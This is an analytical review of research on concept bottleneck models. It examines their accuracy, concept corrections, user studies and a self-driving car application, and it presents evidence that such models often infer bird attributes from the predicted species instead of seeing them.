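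- f and g minimise Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)]

In joint training, errors in the final prediction also change the encoder. A unit can move away from its concept if that improves the prediction, and the weight λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes this. As λ approaches 0, the concept labels have less and less influence, and the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer. With a very large λ, it behaves like a sequential model.

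### Accuracy and readable concepts in 2020

Koh and colleagues claimed that concept bottleneck models come close to the accuracy of ordinary networks, make predictions that people can read in familiar terms, give better answers after correction, and in some cases are more robust to misleading backgrounds. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't support the others.

| Model | Species error (CUB) | Concept error (CUB) | Grade error (x-rays) | Concept error (x-rays) |
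|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.093 (linear probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (linear probe) |
| Multitask network | 0.162 | | 0.425 | |

The CUB columns show the share of wrong answers. The x-ray columns show the root mean square error, which is roughly the size of a typical mistake. Severity grades run from 0 to 3 because Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest of the original five grades.

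"Concept Bottleneck Models" describes the accuracy of CBMs as comparable to that of standard networks. This is fair for the x-rays, where the CBMs were slightly more accurate. For the birds, it depends on the training scheme. The joint model misidentified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the standard network, but models trained with the other two schemes made over a third more mistakes than the standard network.

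The comparison also favors the CBMs, since they learn from concept labels that the standard network never receives. The multitask network is a fairer comparison because it learns to predict both concepts and species, but doesn't base its species prediction on the predicted concepts. It had the lowest species error of all. Concept labels seem to help bird recognition, while the bottleneck seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. But a user can't correct a multitask network's species prediction by changing its concept predictions, because one doesn't depend on the other.

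The x-ray models also needed less data. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the x-rays matched a standard network trained on all of them, though every x-ray in that quarter needed ten extra labels. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for a simple case in which the concepts are noisy linear functions of d normally distributed inputs, and the answer is a noisy linear function of k concepts. With very many training examples, they derive

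(excess error of independent CBM) / (excess error of standard model) ≤ ((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Excess error is the error beyond what noise makes unavoidable, and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the noise variances of the concepts and the answer. With 10 concepts and 1,000 inputs, the bound is 0.10 when σ_C² is a tenth of σ_Y², and about 0.5 when the two are equal. So a few cleanly measured concepts should help most. The bound compares how fast two linear models learn, and it assumes that the concepts contain everything the answer depends on, which may not be true of bird attributes.

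The main evidence that bottleneck models learn readable concepts is their low concept error. On CUB, a bottleneck model got about four of the 112 labels wrong per photograph. A linear probe on the standard network, the same kind of classifier that yields a CAV, got about ten wrong. On the x-rays, the correlation between predicted and labelled findings was 0.84 for the bottleneck models and 0.72 for the best probe. Probes on a self-explaining neural network, which is designed to learn readable features without concept labels, did no better than ordinary probes on the x-rays.

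This supports training on the concepts when their names are known in advance, but it doesn't show that every concept the model outputs is a reason for its prediction. An encoder can have a low concept error even if it predicts the attributes of a bird's belly from its breast.

### Swapping the background

To test robustness, Koh and colleagues made TravelingBirds. They cut each bird out of its CUB photograph and pasted it onto a photograph of a place, such as a forest path or a coffee shop. In training, each species had its own kind of background. For testing, they shuffled the pairing, so a network that had learned to recognise cuckoos by the forest path would fail.

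The standard network had an error of 0.627, compared with 0.482 for the joint and independent CBMs and 0.496 for the sequential CBM. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing concepts. Black wings, for example, occur in many species and so appear against many kinds of background, which makes the background a weaker clue to "black wings" than to any one species.

This seems right but incomplete, because an encoder could have learned every concept label from the background alone. In the training images, each kind of place belonged to a single species, and all photographs of a species had the same concept labels. Learning the labels this way would have meant memorising which of the 200 kinds of place go with black wings, which is presumably harder than learning to recognise wings. The background also still affected the CBMs. Their concept error was about 0.07, twice as high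 as on the original photographs, and they misidentified nearly half the birds. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

### Correction with the true labels

Unlike most other explanation methods, CBMs are claimed to let a person improve the model's answers by correcting its concepts. Koh and colleagues tested this in 2020 without human participants, using the dataset's own labels to simulate the corrections.

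For the x-rays, the researchers first measured on a separate set of images which corrections helped most, then always corrected the findings in that order. After two corrections, the grade error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Once all ten findings had their labelled values, the independent model had the lowest error, as expected, since its label predictor was trained on labelled values. Without corrections, its error was slightly higher than that of the other models.

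Part of this gain comes from how the data were labelled. Radiologists use these same findings to decide the grade, so correct findings nearly determine it. The dataset also sets findings to zero when neither knee ever reached grade 2. These "true" values follow from the grade, so using them as corrections gives the model information about the grade.

The problem is larger for CUB, because the corrected values come from labels shared by the whole species. If every species has its own combination of labels, replacing all the concepts amounts to looking up the species in a table. Koh and colleagues made the test somewhat more realistic by marking attributes of hidden body parts as absent. They acknowledge that the results are still optimistic, because they assume experts never make mistakes and birds of one species never differ. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after the simulation corrected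 several randomly chosen groups of attributes.

In the same experiments, replacing predicted findings with true ones slightly increased the error of one x-ray model, which had been trained jointly with a low concept weight (λ = 0.01). The concept units had diverged from their concepts during training, so the label predictor relied on information in the predictions that the true values lacked.

The bird results had a similar limitation. The joint model had the best species accuracy of the three, but it was the only one that corrections did not improve. Its label predictor takes raw concept scores, before the logistic function is applied, and no raw score corresponds to "certainly present". Koh and colleagues therefore inserted the 95th percentile of the training scores for a concept that was present, and the 5th for one that was absent. When they connected the label predictor to probabilities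 instead, corrections worked better, but the species error rose from 0.199 to 0.224.

Replacing the small non-linear network that predicts the label with a linear layer left the x-ray models about as accurate, but corrections improved them less. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. The result is inconvenient for anyone who wants both readable reasons and useful corrections, since a linear layer is the easiest kind of label predictor to read.

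### Imperfect correctors and missing concepts

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020 and found that 72 of them used the CUB dataset. They object that many common datasets have unreliable concept labels and no practical reason to correct a concept. They instead propose two synthetic benchmarks, in which they know the true rule and can change one condition at a time.

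The first benchmark imitates decision support, where a model assists a person who makes the final decision. It consists of pictures of fictional robots that are either "Glorps" or "Drents". Features such as the shape of the head and feet determine the probability of each type. Anyone can check these features in a picture but can't easily tell the type without the model. An ordinary neural network trained only on the type labels reached 88% accuracy, so a CBM is worth using here only if corrections raise its accuracy above that.

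Skirzyński and colleagues tried three sources of corrections. One always gave the true label, one was a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on each concept, and one was a large language model that was given the picture. They also compared a list of the seven concepts in the true rule with a list of twelve concepts that annotators might have listed after seeing a limited sample, which included only six of the ten kinds of robot foot. The table gives the accuracy of the standard CBM in per cent.

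| Concepts | Source of corrections | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the true rule | True labels | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| From the true rule | Simulated expert | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| From the true rule | Language model | 84.5 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| From a limited sample | True labels | 77.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| From a limited sample | Simulated expert | 77.6 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
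| From a limited sample | Language model | 77.6 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 80.3 |

With the right concepts and perfect corrections, the CBM beat the ordinary network by about four points, and nearly all of the gain came from the first correction. With the simulated expert, the CBM barely matched the ordinary network after one correction and got worse with further corrections, probably because the model was already right about many concepts and the expert, who is wrong one time in five, replaced some correct values with wrong ones.

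The language model was about as accurate as the simulated expert overall but much less useful. Averaged over both lists, the expert recovered 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot has knees, where it did no better than guessing, and this was also the concept the CBM most often got wrong. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the expert's and the language model's answers about knees, the gains swapped too. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, which depends on whether it is right where the CBM is wrong.

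Corrections could not make up for a missing concept. With the concept list from the limited sample, the CBM stayed about two points below the ordinary network even after every concept was corrected. In the test set, 40% of the robots had a kind of foot that was absent from training, and none of the foot concepts on the list applied to them. With every concept corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. With the concepts from the true rule, it classified 91% of the robots with new feet and 93% of the rest correctly.

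Three newer architectures let extra information from the image reach the label predictor, but they didn't beat the ordinary network with this list either. One of them, the concept embedding model, represents each concept by a learned vector instead of a single number. Skirzyński and colleagues could read the missing foot shape from its vectors with 99% accuracy, but its label predictor, which had learned from other kinds of feet, made little use of this information.

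Machine-labelled concepts gave the worst results. When CLIP, a model that matches images with text, supplied the training labels, correcting all concepts to their true values lowered the standard CBM's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the model's own concept predictions to 0 or 1 caused a similar drop, although it changes no yes-or-no answer. This suggests leakage, the extra information that concept scores can carry beyond those answers.

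Fixing the direction in which a concept may affect the answer could also remove most of the benefit of correction if the direction is wrong. Practitioners sometimes impose this restriction, for instance because doctors know that a symptom makes a disease more likely. Skirzyński and colleagues deliberately chose the wrong direction for the knees, which set that concept's weight to zero. Accuracy in training fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy on new robots before any correction improved because the model no longer depended on a concept it couldn't detect. Someone who compared only these accuracies would have preferred the restricted model, but correcting every concept now added only one or two points instead of about eight.

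### Checking part of a Sudoku

The second benchmark tests automation, where a model handles routine cases alone and passes the rest to a person. The task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku is valid. The board's nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks give 27 concepts, each true if that row, column or block contains the digits 1 to 9 exactly once. The board is valid only if all 27 are true. When a CBM's prediction is uncertain, a person can check a few rows or blocks instead of the whole board.

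Skirzyński and colleagues generated 1,000 boards with handwritten digits and required each model to be right on 99% of the boards it decided. They measured the benefit as

work saved = share of boards the model decides − average share of the 27 concepts a person checks per board

With clear images, the standard CBM resolved 79.8% of the boards without help, compared with 2.6% for the ordinary network. Letting a person check up to three concepts on each unresolved board raised the CBM's saved work to 81.9%, a gain that could be due to chance. When the person checked all 27 concepts, the model resolved 88.5% of the boards, but the saved work fell to 74.5% because the checking took more work than it saved.

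Blurring the images reduced the accuracy of each concept detector by a few points, but the standard CBM then decided only 58.8% of the boards on its own. Small error rates compound over 27 concepts. If errors are independent and occur at a rate ε, the chance of at least one error on a board is 1 − (1 − ε)²⁷, which is 24% for ε = 1% and 56% for ε = 3%.

The wide gap between the CBM and the ordinary network shows how useful it can be to divide a task into known parts. It's less clear how much of the gap is due to the bottleneck itself, because the CBM received 27 extra labels for every training board, and a simple rule fully determines the answer from those labels. Skirzyński and colleagues expect the result to carry over to tasks of the same form, such as checking that an application has every required section, but recognising a bird has no such rule.

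### Phishing emails and sparrows

People may not check every concept they are shown, as a simulated expert does. Earlier studies of people using concept explanations were small. Das and colleagues (2023) had 15 participants per condition, and Furby and colleagues (2025) had 13 in a study with non-experts who played Blackjack.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two much larger experiments with participants from Prolific, an online recruitment service, for *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people decided whether photographs from CUB showed a Savannah or a Le Conte's sparrow. Each CBM used only six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

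Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. One group had no help, one saw only the model's answer, one also saw the detected concepts, and one could also change the concepts and watch the answer update. Everyone judged ten items without feedback on their answers. The model was correct on eight of the ten, so a participant who always followed it would have scored 80%.

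| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, and the three did not differ significantly. For birds, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without help, but not significantly better than the group that saw only the answer. The answer-only group did not do significantly better than the group without help. The best results were only three points above what people would have achieved by always agreeing with the model.

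The clearest sign that concepts help came from emails that the model misclassified. People who saw the concepts but couldn't change them judged 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. The difference was only just significant, but it's important if it holds, because the main reason to look at a model's concepts is to notice its mistakes.

Participants used corrections roughly as intended. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%, which fits the suspicion that it is harder to agree on "time pressure" than on stripes. But participants left most of the wrong concepts unchanged, and about a third of those who could change concepts never did. A benchmark that assumes users correct every mistake overestimates what such users would gain.

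Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs, especially their interactive part, can improve people's accuracy more than an answer alone does, provided the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people engage with them. For interaction, this conclusion depends largely on two comparisons from the bird study. People were right in 88% of the cases where they changed a concept and 79% of the cases where they didn't. Without the participants who never changed anything, accuracy in the interactive group rose to 86%, compared with 79% in the answer-only group, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

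Participants chose whether to interact, so neither comparison is between randomly assigned groups. More motivated people may have changed more concepts and also looked more carefully at the birds. Bogani and colleagues reply that motivation is unlikely to explain everything, because the same exclusion made no difference in the email study. This is some reassurance, but careful looking could matter more for unfamiliar sparrows than for emails. When all participants are compared as originally assigned, the difference (83% against 79%) could easily be due to chance.

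In the bird study, Bogani and colleagues also excluded 209 of 551 participants for failing attention checks or leaving the browser tab too often, compared with 38 of 401 in the email study. They selected photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand. This was sensible given CUB's species-level labels, but it makes the test easier than one using the unmodified dataset.

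Changing concepts made participants more confident about the birds than people without help were, but it may also have made them trust the model slightly less. In both studies, participants who had changed concepts agreed less than the answer-only group that the system could do the task better than a novice. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad here, because the model is wrong one time in five.

### A concept layer in a self-driving car

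The most ambitious test with people took place in a car. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which adds a concept layer to the neural network that plans a self-driving car's path. The expanded study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the robotaxi company Motional appeared in *Nature* on 2 September 2026.

CW-Net sits in the middle of an existing planner and converts the planner's internal activations into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner has to use those concepts to choose a path. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained it on 130 million labelled driving scenes and also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions. Motional's Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*,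 reports that its driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%.

Here people read the concepts to predict what the car would do, but didn't correct them. The team tested CW-Net with a safety driver on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. In one situation Tomov describes, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there.

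In another situation, the car stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed the planner had accounted for the cyclist. CW-Net's concepts indicated that it had not. A separate safety system was braking, and the planner's path would have led to a collision. After seeing this, the driver became more careful around the cyclist.

Two such cases can illustrate the method but can't measure its benefit. Larger online studies tested for that benefit with non-experts, using driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved participants' predictions of the car's behaviour.

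The team chose an experimental planner with known gaps and situations in which the obvious explanation was wrong. This is a reasonable way to test whether an explanation can correct a mistaken belief, but it doesn't show how often such explanations would help in ordinary driving, where the obvious explanation is usually right.

In MIT News, Kenny calls the method "causally faithful" because the concepts determine the car's path. A faithful concept can still be false about the road, which is why the imaginary stopped vehicle was useful. But the concept layer also makes classification errors, as The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes from the study's validation results. A driver who sees a false concept therefore can't tell whether the planner reacted to something imaginary or the concept layer mislabelled something real.

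The Rundown AI reports that the project's page calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in few scenarios and with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the displayed probabilities, and they may not have that time when a car is about to hit a cyclist.

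## What a high concept accuracy does and does not show

Much of the case for concept bottleneck models rests on their concept accuracy. On CUB, the models that Koh and colleagues trained match about 97% of the concept labels. This accuracy alone doesn't show that a model which usually gets "yellow belly" right has learned what a yellow belly looks like, and testing on CUB's photographs can't provide the missing evidence.

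### From matching labels to learning a concept

For the yellow belly, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- On new photographs, the model's answer nearly always matches the label.
- The label nearly always describes the belly in the photograph correctly.
- Nothing else in these photographs would let a model match the label so often.
- Therefore the model responds to the colour of the belly.

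Concept accuracy measures how often a model's concept predictions match the labels, but a high score is less impressive than it sounds when most labels are negative. At Koh and colleagues' ratio of nine negative labels to one positive, a model that always predicted "absent" would be right 90% of the time.

The labels used as "ground truth" are less reliable than that term suggests. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) checked 17 of the 112 attributes in photographs of species that the majority vote had marked as having them. The worker who labelled the photograph had marked the attribute as present in only 57.5% of cases. Saralajew and colleagues found a much higher agreement of 82%, probably because their figure also counts the many attributes that both sets of labels mark as absent.

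The third premise is the hardest to establish. Discordant samples can show whether a model responds to the belly or the breast, but the model could also rely on the shape of the bill, the background or anything else that correlates with yellow bellies. The attribute must therefore vary independently of everything else in the test data.

An ordinary test set doesn't do this, because it has the same correlations as the training set. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives the usual split of CUB as 5,994 photographs for training and 5,794 for testing. The test photographs are new, but they show the same 200 species with the same concept labels.

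### Recognise the species, look up the attributes

CUB's class-level labels make the problem extreme, because there are at most 200 different lists of labels, one per species. A network could recognise the species and output its list without detecting any attribute separately.

How accurate would such a network be? It gets every concept right when it recognises the species. When it picks the wrong species, it gets wrong only the attributes on which the two species differ:

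concept error = species error × share of attributes that differ

The standard network of Koh and colleagues had a species error of 0.175. Suppose we looked up the attributes of each species it predicted, and that a wrongly chosen species differed from the right one in 20% of the attributes. The concept error would then be 0.175 × 0.20 = 0.035, about as good as the real bottleneck models, which had errors of 0.031 to 0.034. If the confused species differed in only 10% of the attributes, the lookup would do better than the real models, with an error of 0.018. Both percentages are hypothetical.

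Bottleneck models would have much the same concept accuracy if they worked this way, but that doesn't prove that they do. There are also many possibilities in between, since a network has to recognise the species from something in the image. It might identify a goldfinch by its yellow belly and black wings and fill in the other 110 labels from those two. Only some of its concept predictions would then depend on the attributes they name, and the average accuracy doesn't show which.

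With class-level labels, a model can even score higher by inferring attributes from the bird's class than by reporting only what is visible. If a branch hides the bird's tail, the label still gives the tail's colour, so a model that reported only visible attributes would lose accuracy. This argument applies less to the x-ray models, because two knees with the same severity grade can have different findings.

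### Maps of the important pixels

One way to find out what a concept prediction depends on is to identify the pixels that affect it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) does this with saliency maps for CBMs trained on CUB. Its main method, Integrated Gradients, gradually turns a baseline image (here random noise) into the photograph and adds up each pixel's influence on the output along the way.

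Saliency maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird. For "leg colour", three different saliency methods failed to highlight the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training. The problem recurs in the appendix, where both models had predicted the concepts correctly for every photograph. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that the concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

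A few example pictures are limited evidence for that conclusion, and all those in the appendix come from the training set. A folded wing also covers much of a perched bird, so a map highlighting the whole bird is weaker evidence of a problem with the wing concept than a map missing the leg is for the leg concept. The larger problem is that a map can miss the leg either because the model doesn't use it or because the map is wrong. Earlier research had found saliency methods fragile, and in the TCAV paper's caption test, people using saliency maps did barely better than guessing. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

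### Covering the tail

A more direct test is to hide the body part and see whether the prediction changes. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels sufficient to fully predict it. A model respects locality if changes outside that region don't affect its prediction of the concept.

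On CUB, the researchers used the recorded positions of body parts to black out the area around one part, except for pixels closer to another part. They measured how much the predicted probability of each concept changed, and compared this with the change after covering an unrelated part. They ran the same test on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

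| Model | CUB, own part covered | CUB, other part covered | COCO, own object covered | COCO, other object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | | |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The label-free CBM gets its concepts from language models instead of human labels, and the probabilistic CBM represents each concept by a distribution instead of a single value. For all four models, covering the relevant part of a bird had almost the same effect as covering an irrelevant one. In one example, the predicted tail colour stayed the same when the tail was no longer visible. Raman and colleagues infer that the model predicts the tail's colour from the head and body.

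The numbers are small partly because most attributes are rare. If a model already gives "red tail" a probability near zero, covering the tail can hardly lower it. Raman and colleagues therefore also looked at just the tail predictions in which the model was at least 75% confident, and even large masks changed those very little. Filling the masks with average colours instead of black made no difference.

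This is better evidence than the saliency maps, and it fits the lookup argument well. But a model trained on CUB's species labels is doing what it was trained to do when it names the colour of a hidden tail. The failure matters to a user who takes "white tail" to describe what is visible in the photograph. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, point out that the training does not tie a concept to a particular area of the image.

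To test whether locality holds when concepts are independent, Raman and colleagues drew images with a triangle or a square at each of up to eight positions, so that the shape at one position gave no information about the others. All the models reached perfect concept accuracy. They then searched for the change outside a concept's region that would most alter the model's prediction for that concept. The prediction moved by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 for networks with seven layers.

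The paper treats this as a failure of locality even without correlations to exploit. I agree, but the search produces images far from the training images, and such a search can fool most neural networks. The paper's results also include a masking test for the seven-layer CBM on these drawings, although the caption describes it as omitted. Covering the right shape changed the prediction by 0.500, compared with 0.052 for covering another shape. If those figures are correct, the network relied mainly on the right shape when the shapes were independent, although deliberate tampering elsewhere in the image could still change its prediction.

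Raman and colleagues also prove a result that extends the lookup argument beyond species labels. Suppose a model knows some concepts perfectly and has s clues from them to another concept. Each clue is right with probability at least 1 − α and is available in at least a share β of the images. Then a predictor exists that uses only the clues and has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s

If ten clues are each right 98% of the time and available in 30% of images, the bound on the error rate is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.048, where 0.7¹⁰ is the chance that no clue is available. A model could therefore reach 95% accuracy on a concept without examining it, whatever kind of labels the dataset has. This calculation assumes that the clues occur independently. If they tend to occur together, more images will have none.

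### One attribute replaced at a time

Covering a bird's tail removes information, so the model may have to guess. The images in SUB instead show an attribute that contradicts the rest of the bird, such as a needle-shaped bill on a cardinal. Bader and colleagues generated 38,400 of these images from 33 CUB species and 32 replacement attributes, changing one attribute in each image.

The text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev generated the pictures from written prompts. When prompted for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, it produced a typical Blue Jay, so image generators also have trouble with unfamiliar combinations.

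To get around this, Bader and colleagues generate two pictures from the same noise. One prompt describes the wanted bird with its new attribute, and the other describes a bird for which that attribute is easy to draw. At each step the generator predicts what noise to remove from each picture. The method replaces the two predictions with their average where they are similar and leaves them alone where they differ strongly. It averages everything at first but has stopped averaging by the end, so the pictures finish separately. They then discard the second picture.

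The researchers checked the species, attributes and pictures thoroughly. They kept only the 33 species for which a classifier with 88% accuracy on CUB correctly identified all 20 trial pictures. They also kept only the 45 attributes that InternVL, a model that answers questions about images, recognised with at least 90% accuracy on CUB. For each pairing of species and attribute, they generated 500 pictures, removed those in which InternVL didn't detect the new attribute, and kept the 50 for which its confidence was highest. Four volunteers then checked 40 random pictures per attribute. The researchers dropped attributes that the volunteers clearly confirmed in fewer than 90% of pictures, and pairings in which too much else about the bird had changed. This left 32 attributes and 768 pairings. According to the volunteers' checks, 98.9% of the labels were correct for the 17 attributes that are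 also among the usual 112 for CUB.

The table gives the results for those 17 attributes in per cent. "Graded" labels use the workers' certainty instead of a yes or no. Bader and colleagues don't report the average of the two SUB scores, but it is useful because a model that always gave the same answer would average 50.

| Model | Training labels | New attribute found | Old attribute dropped | Average of the two | All concepts on CUB |
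|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | Species | 40.8 | 51.6 | 46.2 | 96.7 |
| CBM, joint | Species | 34.3 | 54.0 | 44.2 | 96.9 |
| CBM, one network per concept | Species | 0.4 | 100.0 | 50.2 | 79.4 |
| Concept embedding model | Species | 45.7 | 87.2 | 66.5 | 81.3 |
| CBM, independent | Species, graded | 12.9 | 94.0 | 53.5 | 85.5 |
| CBM, joint | Species, graded | 5.8 | 94.0 | 49.9 | 86.1 |
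| CBM, independent | Photograph | 32.8 | 73.6 | 53.2 | 85.3 |
| CBM, joint | Photograph | 27.1 | 67.1 | 47.1 | 86.0 |
| CBM, independent | Photograph, graded | 11.2 | 91.6 | 51.4 | 82.6 |
| CBM, joint | Photograph, graded | 6.1 | 92.4 | 49.2 | 75.8 |
| People | | 94.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 | 82.5 |

The two models with about 97% accuracy on CUB found the new attribute in 41% and 34% of the pictures. Bader and colleagues stress that every model did worse than a coin toss at finding it, but this comparison is a little unfair to models that rarely answer "present". On the average of the two scores, the concept embedding model did clearly better than a fixed answer, and the other models were all within about six points of 50.

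The model with a separate network for each concept seems to have answered "absent" almost every time, and it still matched 79.4% of CUB's labels. (If so, about a fifth of the labels in this comparison are positive, and the 90% from Koh and colleagues' ratio is too high for a model that always answers "absent".)

Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the predicted species. In their opening example, a CBM shown a Blue Jay with a yellow crown output exactly the concept list of an ordinary Blue Jay. The average scores fit this explanation less well. A network that recognised the original species and output its usual attributes would never find the new attribute or drop the old one, so it would score 0 on both. The independent CBM scored 41% and 52%. It may have used the changed part to some extent, or it may have mistaken the edited bird for another species and output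 that species' attributes. The scores don't show which explanation is correct, but under either one, 97% on CUB would not prove that the model recognises the attributes.

Labelling each photograph separately didn't solve the problem either. Photographs of a species no longer all have the same list of attributes, but the birds look much alike, so the species is still a good predictor of each attribute.

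Bader and colleagues also tested six vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text. For each group of attributes, such as crown colours, the models had to choose one attribute or "none".

| Model | New attribute found | Old attribute dropped |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B32 | 39.2 | 73.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | 45.5 | 73.2 |
| SigLIP B/16 | 45.2 | 77.5 |
| SigLIP 400m/16 | 45.7 | 81.7 |
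| SigLIP2 B/16 | 40.0 | 76.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.8 | 77.6 |
| Random choice | 9.3 | 90.7 |
| People | 92.4 | 97.3 |

The models identified the new attribute far more often than chance, but they also predicted the old, absent one two to three times as often as chance. This is probably because most Blue Jays in any large collection of bird pictures have the usual crown. CUB's majority vote can't be the cause, because these models didn't learn from it.

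### Are generated birds a fair test?

A defender of CBMs could reply that these networks learned from photographs, but SUB tests them on generated pictures. Perhaps they fail because the generated feathers have an odd texture, and would recognise a pink crown in a real photograph.

People found the new attribute in 94% of the pictures, which rules out the simplest form of this objection. The species classifier also identified all the trial pictures of the 33 species, so generated images don't confuse every network trained on CUB. But the researchers chose those species because the classifier succeeded on them, and the trial pictures had no replaced attributes. The edits sometimes changed more than they should have. Volunteers judged 27 of the 33 species recognisable more than half of the time, and only 10 more than 90% of the time.

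Bader and colleagues leave out an obvious control, which is to score bottleneck models on generated pictures of ordinary, unedited birds. Without it, the comparison between CUB and SUB changes both the source of the pictures and the combination of attributes. If a CBM matched 95% of the labels on generated pictures of ordinary Blue Jays and failed only when the crown changed, the unusual combination would be responsible. If it matched only 60% on the ordinary ones, much of the fall would come from using generated pictures. The synthetic benchmarks of Skirzyński and colleagues change one condition at a time.

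So the size of the drop is uncertain. I still expect a large part of it to come from the new combinations, because the masking test, which used real photographs, also suggests that CBMs infer attributes from the rest of the bird. Tests that vary the correlation between two concepts in drawn scenes avoid the change of image type.

### Concept labels written by machines

Human labels are expensive, so many newer CBMs are trained on labels from a vision-language model. This makes it uncertain whether the labels are right, as well as what the network learned from them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compares such labels with the ones that come with CelebA, CUB and Shapes3D. Shapes3D consists of drawn objects with 42 concepts for colour, size and shape. The table gives precision, roughly how often the model's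 labels are right, followed by recall, roughly how many of the correct labels it finds.

| Labelling model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

All three failed on the drawn objects, although "red object" must be one of the easiest concepts. Debole and colleagues suspect that drawn scenes differ too much from the models' training images. They tested fairly small models to limit the cost, and larger ones may do better.

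Grounding DINO's result on CUB looks almost too good, because the reference labels are the species-level labels, with which the human workers often disagreed. One possible reason for the high result is that the labelling process used the species. The prompt that Debole and colleagues describe for LLaVA has a slot for the image's class, and a model given the species can supply its usual attributes without using the photograph.

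Debole and colleagues then trained CBMs on the machine-generated labels and compared them with a CBM trained on the datasets' own labels. Each cell gives the score for the final answer, then the score for the concepts. The task in CelebA is to predict gender.

| Model and source of labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, dataset's labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
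| Naïve, LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo, CLIP | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM, CLIP | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

The label-free CBM's final answers were about as good as the ordinary CBM's on all three datasets, although its concepts were far worse, so a good final answer is no evidence of good concepts. Debole and colleagues describe the concept scores as areas under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 0.5, but oddly, many are well below that. The scores are probably safer for ranking the models than as absolute values.

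Poor labels can lower the accuracy of the final answer. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that 10% noise in CUB's labels reduced accuracy by 16.6%, and that noise in the concept labels caused nearly all of the loss. The CBM trained on LLaVA's labels lost much less, possibly because LLaVA's mistakes are more regular. A label that is wrong for every photograph of a species can still help to identify the species.

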